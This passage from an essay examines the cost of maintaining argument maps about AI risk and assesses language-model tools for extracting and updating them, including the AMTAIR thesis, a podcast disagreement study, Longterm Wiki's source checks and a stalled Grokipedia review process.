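The first is that the work of recording an argument mostly benefits someone other than the writer. If Ana spends an hour recording why she changed her credence in C1, she gains little, because she already knows why, and the person who benefits may be a stranger two years later. *Negotiating the Construction of Organisational Memory Using Hypermedia Argument Spaces* (Buckingham Shum, 1996) draws on field studies by Alison Kidd, who found that people who work with ideas often have little further use for information once they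 have digested it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks was in a better position when he documented the design of his own beach house in 1974, because he would use the record himself and have to live with the result. He recorded changes made along the way and later assessed the house against his original aims.

A second cause is that a map's structure preserves an early view of the problem. A map of Bostrom's argument drawn in 2014, with a sudden jump in AI capabilities near the centre, would have had no good place for the later arguments about gradual change. Its owner could have kept every existing claim current and still missed the change in the debate, because covering it required redrawing the map.

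The third reason maps go stale is the work of checking. A short correction, such as METR's in March 2026, can require checks throughout a map, and the person who makes the first change rarely has time to do them all.

Finally, funding runs out and software is discontinued. QuestMap, a commercial successor to gIBIS, had a few long-term industrial users before market pressures ended it. LessWrong's earlier prediction tool ran on a service from another organisation, Ought, and when Ought closed the service, LessWrong could only keep the old questions as a read-only copy. MTAIR also depended on grants and commercial software. A national taskforce updated Australia's COVID-19 treatment guidelines weekly at first, but stopped in mid-2023 when the funding ran out.

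### What a map of 200 claims would cost

Suppose a map has 200 claims joined by 300 arrows, so that on average 1.5 claims rest directly on each one. In a typical year, outside events or corrections make 60 claims need revision. After each revision the editor checks the claims that rest on it, and a third of those checks lead to another revision. Each revision therefore causes half a revision more, on average, and the total is:

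60 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 120 revisions

These require 120 × 1.5 = 180 checks. The times in the table are guesses, chosen for someone who already knows the subject.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for new evidence | 2 hours a week | 104 |
| Scheduled reviews | Every claim twice a year, 10 minutes each | 67 |
| Revising claims | 120 revisions, 45 minutes each | 90 |
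| Checking dependent claims | 180 checks, 15 minutes each | 45 |
| Adding claims | 20 new claims, 90 minutes each | 30 |
| Total | | 336 |

That is about six and a half hours a week. At $75 an hour, the work would cost roughly $25,000 a year, so the $300,000 that Arbital raised could have paid for nearly 12 years of it. A dozen volunteers could share it by giving about half an hour a week each, but a volunteer may spend all of that time reading, because anyone who checks whether K needs revising has to understand C1, C2, C3 and the warrant W.

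The total leaves out arguments about wording, which could easily take longer than everything else. It also changes with the assumptions:

| Change | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 30 claims need revision at first, not 60 | 268 |
| Half of the checks lead to another revision, not a third | 471 |
| 100 claims on the same subject | 220 |
| 40 claims, with 1 hour a week of watching | 98 |

Halving the number of initial revisions, to Shojania's one-year rate of 15%, saves only a fifth of the time. About half of the original total is spent looking for changes, which an editor has to do whether or not she finds any. Language models might do some of that searching.

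The second row shows why tightly linked maps take so much work to maintain. When half of the checks lead to another revision, each revision causes an average of 0.75 more, and the total doubles to 240 revisions. If two thirds of the checks did, each revision would cause one more, and the total would grow without limit. On a real map without loops, the chain would still end, but perhaps only after the editor had reworked most of the claims above the original change.

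When nobody maintains a map, its conclusions go out of date faster than its individual claims. If 30% of claims need revision in a year and nobody revises them, 70% of the map is still current. But the conclusion K rests on C1, C2, C3 and W, and if each goes out of date independently, the chance that all four are still current is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A reader who spot-checked a few boxes would greatly overestimate how likely K's support is to be current.

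### Which remedies would help

Cutting the map from 200 claims to 100 reduces the upkeep by only about a third, because somebody still has to watch the same field. A map of 40 claims on a narrower subject needs about two hours a week, which one person could plausibly manage alongside another job. If users of gIBIS were typical, many of the claims to cut will be uncontroversial ones that somebody wrote out in detail because they were easy. But cutting also removes routes to the conclusion, and people who read a shortened fault tree gave too little weight to whatever was missing, so the map should keep a box for "K comes about in some other way", with its own credence.

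Naming an owner makes clear who has to do each check. After shared leadership slowed Arbital down, Andreev came to believe that every part of a project needs one person who is ultimately responsible for it. But an owner can leave, lose interest or burn out, as Andreev did, so the entry for C1 should name a deputy as well as Ana. If neither responds to a reminder, the registry should mark the claim as unowned.

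Owners can become possessive too. When LessWrong imported Arbital, it brought over "lenses", separate versions of a page on the same subject. Someone who thinks she can explain a topic better can write a new lens without changing the earlier author's work. This avoids a fight over edits, but on an argument map, maintainers would have to keep two versions of a claim up to date and specify which one other claims rest on.

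Review dates are easy to set and make neglect visible, but they don't give anyone time to do the reviews. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, long expected its authors to update them every two years. Many missed the deadline, and Cochrane later moved towards updating reviews as needed. Fixed dates also encourage people to click "no change" without looking. A registry's maintainers could ask each reviewer to name one new source she consulted, and could set different intervals for different claims. C1 might need a review every three months as long as METR keeps publishing measurements, but W depends more on theory and could wait a year.

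Tying the map to a decision looks like the most promising remedy, because it changes who benefits from the upkeep. Operators of nuclear plants keep their risk models current partly because regulators require it. Without a regulator, a grant-maker could use the map to decide each year whether to fund research on testing AI systems, which would give its staff their own reason to check O and R first. Before adding a claim to the list for regular review, an editor could ask which decision would change if the claim's credence moved from 0.3 to 0.7. If nobody can name one, the claim can stay on the map without regular review.

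But the benefit needs to come soon. Buckingham Shum and colleagues aimed for "value now, value later". A trained person maps the discussion during a meeting to help the participants understand each other, and the map is useful afterwards as a record. *Supporting Collaborative Analysis and Design with Hypertext Functionality* reports success with this approach at the American telephone company Bell Atlantic, and attributes it to the combination of linked software, a set framework for modelling problems and skilled facilitation. Copying only the software would leave out the facilitator, who does most of the work.

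Using the map to make a decision can also bias it, because people who want a project to go ahead have a reason not to revise a credence when the change would hurt their case. The same can happen to a safety case. The grant-maker could reduce this risk by having someone outside the project recheck ten randomly chosen claims each year.

If the owners can't afford any of this, they can retire the map. They would put the date of the last check on every page, export the claims and links in a format that other software can read, and turn off voting so that people can't add new votes to old wordings. Horn's printed sheets are still a good guide to the debate about thinking machines up to 1998, because readers don't expect them to cover anything later.

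## Extraction and upkeep by language models

About half of the yearly work on the 200-claim map was watching for new evidence and reviewing claims on schedule. Language models are obvious candidates for this work, and for the earlier job of turning prose into claims and links, because they read quickly and cheaply.

### From a page of text to a network

The thesis that took up MTAIR's idea using language models describes a system called AMTAIR. Its implementation chapter, *AMTAIR*, sets out a process that runs roughly as follows:

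1. **Prepare the text.** A program puts the document into a standard form and picks out the sections that contain arguments.
2. **Extract the structure.** A language model, GPT-4 or Claude, identifies causes and effects and writes them in a version of Argdown, a plain-text notation for arguments.
3. **Generate questions.** A program turns each probability the network needs into a question.
4. **Answer the questions.** A language model adds probabilities to the Argdown text. The thesis calls the result BayesDown.
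5. **Build the network.** Ordinary software turns this into a Bayesian network and draws it, with boxes coloured from red (unlikely) to green (likely).

In standard Argdown, an indented line supports or attacks the line it sits under. In AMTAIR's version, it is a cause. The running example would look something like this:

```
[K]: A system acts at scale against its operators' wishes
  + [C1]: Developers build AI systems able to act alone for weeks
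  + [C2]: Some of these systems have unintended goals
  + [C3]: Developers deploy them without noticing
    + [O]: Pre-release testing catches these systems
      + [R]: Test results do not carry over to real use
```

O makes C3 less likely and R makes O less likely, but on the page they look the same as the premises of K. Argdown marks an attack with a minus sign, and the program that reads the outline treats it like a plus. Only the probabilities show whether one claim counts for or against another. They are enough to calculate K, but a reader who wants to know which objections are still unanswered would have to work it out from the tables. The warrant W isn't a cause of anything, so it has no line.

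Separating structure from probabilities lets a person correct the outline before anyone adds numbers to it. This approach was a response to a failed first attempt. According to another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, that attempt got half the boxes subtly wrong and several arrows backwards, and its probabilities had no visible connection to the text. Different runs also produced different structures.

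The first test was a textbook example in which rain and a sprinkler each make the grass wet, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. A network for this example needs seven probabilities: one for rain, two for the sprinkler and four for the grass. AMTAIR uses 18 questions because it has separate questions for how likely each statement is to be true and to be false, and also includes questions about overall probabilities that follow from the others.

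The extra answers could serve as a check, but apparently nobody used them that way in the published results. The results table gives an overall probability of 0.322 for wet grass and 0.448 for the sprinkler. The conditional probabilities in the same table imply 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.45 for wet grass, so the two numbers have evidently been swapped. Each number still adds up to 1 with the probability of the opposite outcome, so checking only those sums wouldn't reveal the mistake.

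### Carlsmith's argument as a test

The thesis then applied AMTAIR to Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The resulting network has 23 boxes and 29 arrows, and the program generated over 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith's main estimate uses six probabilities, so the language model must have supplied most of the answers.

The prompt published in *AMTAIR* instructs the model to estimate probabilities, but not to look for the author's own figures first or to mark which numbers are guesses. BayesDown also has no field for a number's source. One entry gives a 90% chance of deployment if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive, and 75% if incentives are strong and it isn't. A reader can't tell whether those figures came from Carlsmith or GPT-4. If a box has no probability, the drawing program labels it 0.50, which a reader could mistake for a deliberate estimate.

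Another extract gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be about 0.20, but the extract lists 0.05. The error is in the 0.208, which is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4). Disempowerment is his fifth premise, and the product of the first five is 0.054. A simple program could have caught the inconsistency, but the thesis leaves such checks to a future version.

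The thesis also misreports the argument in its own text. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six premises with probabilities, and its footnotes give a second version:

| | Carlsmith's report | Main list in the thesis | Footnotes in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APS systems are feasible by 2070: 65% | Transformative AI this century: 80% | APS systems by 2070: 65% |
| 2 | Strong incentives to build them: 80% | AI systems pursue objectives: 95% | Alignment is difficult: 40% |
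| 3 | Alignment is much harder: 40% | Incentives to seek power: 40% | Deployment despite misalignment: 70% |
| 4 | Damaging power-seeking: 65% | Enough capability to threaten humanity: 65% | Power-seeking: 65% |
| 5 | Permanent disempowerment: 40% | Misalignment despite safety efforts: 50% | Permanent disempowerment: 40% |
| 6 | This is a catastrophe: 95% | Catastrophic outcomes: 65% | This is a catastrophe: 95% |
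| Product | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% |

The thesis gives the total as 5% for both of its versions. Its main list has the same six values as Carlsmith's report, except that 50% replaces one of the 40% figures, but it attaches most of them to different premises. The thesis notes that several versions of the report exist with slightly different estimates. That can't explain the discrepancy, because the six listed values multiply to 6.4% whichever version they came from. It isn't clear whether a person or a language model made the mistake.

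The error also affects the thesis's example of how AMTAIR could evaluate policies. The example supposes that mandatory safety certification makes developers less likely to deploy misaligned systems, which lowers the risk from about 5% to 1.2%. It starts from a 70% chance of deployment, which the thesis attributes to Carlsmith's original model, but none of his six premises has that value.

### What the thesis built and what it expected

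The thesis demonstrates the extraction process, the two example networks and the interactive display, but much of the performance it reports is expected rather than measured. Its summary of results describes what an assessment "would likely reveal", and its figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is a level at which the author thinks the system would be useful. Live links to forecasting sites are only planned, and the thesis doesn't test the policy analysis.

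In the most informative exercise, two people with experience in formal logic each extracted the argument of a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Each took four to six hours, whereas AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. The two people agreed almost completely on the main claims and links, but their conditional probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. This was because the paper mostly uses words such as "may", which a reasonable person could read as any probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

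Ranges like that compound across premises. If a chain has three premises, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, the product could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. A network that shows only 0.17 leaves out this fivefold range. The thesis reports that AMTAIR's probabilities for Carlsmith's argument fell within the range of expert readings, but it gives no scores, and when readings differ this much, it would be hard to fall outside their range. A registry would do better to store the author's word and add a range if somebody needs a number.

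### Reading hundreds of podcast guests

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, the study that traced the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, used language models on a much larger scale. It first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, up to March 2026.

The process starts with a summary of each guest's statements about AI's risks and effects. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extract conclusions and premises from the summary, and GPT-4.1 compares the two versions with the source and decides on the final one. Each premise is a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment, and the models mark it as stated or implied. For example, Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing permanent AI safety is like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs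 for a century or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

The models extracted 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which needed at least one unstated premise that the models had to write. Speakers left about 40% of their value judgments and definitions unstated, but only 5% of their forecasts. The researchers instructed the models to assume charitably that each speaker meant to be coherent, so the models would also have filled in any real holes in a speaker's reasoning.

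Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning. They found no invented content, and both had no reservations about 196 of the chains. If the sample was random and the reviewers would have noticed any invented content, the share of all extracted chains that contain it is probably below about 1.5%. But a reviewer can judge only whether an unstated premise fits the argument, and several premises might fit. In the study of tweets about immigration and COVID-19, people agreed only moderately on whether a premise was missing at all.

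The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones in three debates to find out where people differ. They first decided whether one person could hold both conclusions, then looked for premises that contradicted each other. The table shows root disagreements, which are those that wouldn't disappear if another were settled. The one exception is the share for values in the relationships debate, which covers all disagreements. The figures in brackets are the shares to expect if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often.

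| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs in conflict | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Causal claims | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

On existential risk, guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why, much as the participants in the adversarial collaboration did. On relationships, a larger share of the disagreement was about values, though this could be chance, since there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who is optimistic about AI companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the same kind of good as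 comfort from a person.

The low shares for facts are less meaningful than they look. Many factual premises are background that nobody would dispute, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, and they raise the expected share. If the models had split every fact into two, facts would have seemed even less controversial without anyone changing their mind. The differences between the three debates are probably more reliable, since the same models split the premises in all three.

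If the models misread one conclusion, the error can also affect many comparisons. The existential risk debate has 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, so misreading a single optimistic conclusion can affect about a hundred comparisons. The confidence intervals account for pairs that share a conclusion, but they can't correct a misreading.

The models grouped the causal arguments on each side into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic lines of argument on existential risk. The researchers then matched these up by hand under shared questions. This division of work seems sensible, because a person can read 70 summaries in an afternoon but not 493 podcast episodes.

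### Longterm Wiki checks its facts

Longterm Wiki is an experimental reference site about AI and the long-term future, written by language models. Its creator has warned that uncited percentages may be the model's guesses. In April 2026, its claims page listed 8,428 claims, of which 585 (about 7%) had structured sources.

The site also compares records in its database with outside sources automatically. The April version of Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* and the May version of Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* reported these totals:

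| | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,193 | 10,239 |
| Confirmed | 8,563 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| Contradicted or outdated | 403 | 169 |
| Other issues, such as partly correct | 2,040 | 1,194 |
| Unverifiable | 1,187 | 1,314 |
| "Accuracy rate" | 96% | 98% |

The accuracy rate counts only records that are confirmed, contradicted or outdated, so it leaves out those that are partly correct or unverifiable. The confirmed share rose from 70% to 74%, but the number of confirmed records fell by about 1,000 because the site had checked fewer records. The site may have corrected bad records or dropped them. The May page also lists 14,217 results without explaining how they relate to the 10,239 records.

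These percentages measure how often an automated checker found that a source agreed with a record. They don't show whether the source was right or whether the site had left out something important. The verdicts can also change. In April the checker couldn't verify a statement that OpenAI had removed its profit cap when it restructured, and in May it marked the same statement partly correct. In April it also confirmed a record that lists a string of letters and numbers, apparently an internal code, as the OpenAI Foundation's parent organisation.

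Most of the records shown are easy to check, such as founding dates, revenues and board appointments. A program can check that OpenAI was founded in December 2015 by comparing the record with one reliable document. Arguments are harder to check. Suppose an article supports a conclusion K with claims C1, C2 and C3. One model records them as three separate reasons for K, another as premises that work only together, and a third as a chain in which each leads to the next. All three versions cite the same sentences, so all three pass a source check, but withdrawing C2 affects each version differently. To choose between them, a checker has to work out how the author meant the claims to support K, and the author may never have made that clear.

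### How accurate the models are

*LLMpedia* (Saeed) tested encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims were verifiably true, 30.5% were unverifiable and 1.2% were refuted. Its accuracy would be 98% if unverifiable claims were excluded, as they are in Longterm Wiki's accuracy rate. Unverifiable claims may still be true, but they are of little use to a registry.

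Three families of models also chose to write about very different subjects, with only 7.3% in common. So if someone asks a model to list the arguments about AI risk, the list may depend heavily on which model they ask.

Writing from memory is a different task from extracting claims from a text, and extraction scores depend on the measure used. Reviewers had no reservations about 98% of the podcast chains, each of which they could compare with a source. In the ArgBench tests, models had to judge the claims themselves, and even the best model was poor at spotting claims that needed revision. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't form a ranking. None of them measures whether the links between claims are right, which matters most for a map.

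A second model can catch some of the errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose 100 records in a registry are wrong, and a checker with independent errors would catch 80 of them, leaving 20. If half of the mistakes come from misreadings that the writer and the checker share, the checker catches only 40, and the registry shows the other 60 as confirmed. The risk of shared errors is greatest with AMTAIR's prompt, which has the same model extract a structure and verify it in one answer. The podcast study used models from three companies, which should help, although they probably learned from much of the same text.

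### When the model stops

A language model that maintains a reference work can stop reviewing suggested changes, as happened at Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. The model wrote and edited the articles and decided whether to accept readers' suggestions, at first usually within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that these decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date and found no changes to the text.

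SpaceX's article still didn't mention the company's June stock market flotation weeks later, though several people had submitted it, and readers had no easy way to tell that the article was out of date. A map that a model maintains therefore needs an owner as much as any other map does, and a visible date for its last completed review.

The edit history had also become unreliable. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles in bulk in March. Each suggested edit was attached to a particular passage, so when the passages changed, the log relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. In one article, nine of ten accepted edits were now marked as rejected, although the text still seemed to include them.

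An argument map could break in the same way if somebody extracted it again from scratch. If a second run of AMTAIR had a 95% chance of reproducing each of the 29 arrows in Carlsmith's network, independently of the others, all 29 would match only 23% of the time. Otherwise, Ana's credences and Tom's objections could refer to claims and links that no longer existed. Repeated runs are more useful for comparison, as AMTAIR's prompt suggests. An arrow that appears in every run is probably clear in the text, though all the runs could share a misreading. A person should check any arrow that appears in only some runs. The existing map should stay as it is until an editor accepts a change.

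### What is left for people to do

An editor still has to check a map that a model extracts in two minutes. For the Carlsmith network, that means reviewing 23 boxes, 29 arrows and over 100 probabilities. At three minutes for each box or arrow and one minute for each probability, the review takes more than four hours, about as long as one person took to extract the other paper by hand. The editor may also miss omissions because she is working from someone else's outline, just as people who read the car fault tree were slow to notice what it left out.

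She can save time by being selective. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic and would have caught both the swapped sprinkler figures and the misplaced 0.208. If the model has to attach a quotation to every claim, she can quickly see whether the author made it, and claims without a quotation go on a list of the model's own additions. She can leave most of the probabilities blank until somebody needs them. She would still have to go through the arrows, which would take about an hour and a half at three minutes each.

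Upkeep is probably a better job for a model than extraction, because mistakes do less harm. If a model reads new papers every week and wrongly suggests that one bears on C1, Ana loses a few minutes. A paper it misses does more harm, since nobody will know to look for it. She could check for missed papers by occasionally doing her own search and counting how many of the papers she finds were also on the model's list.
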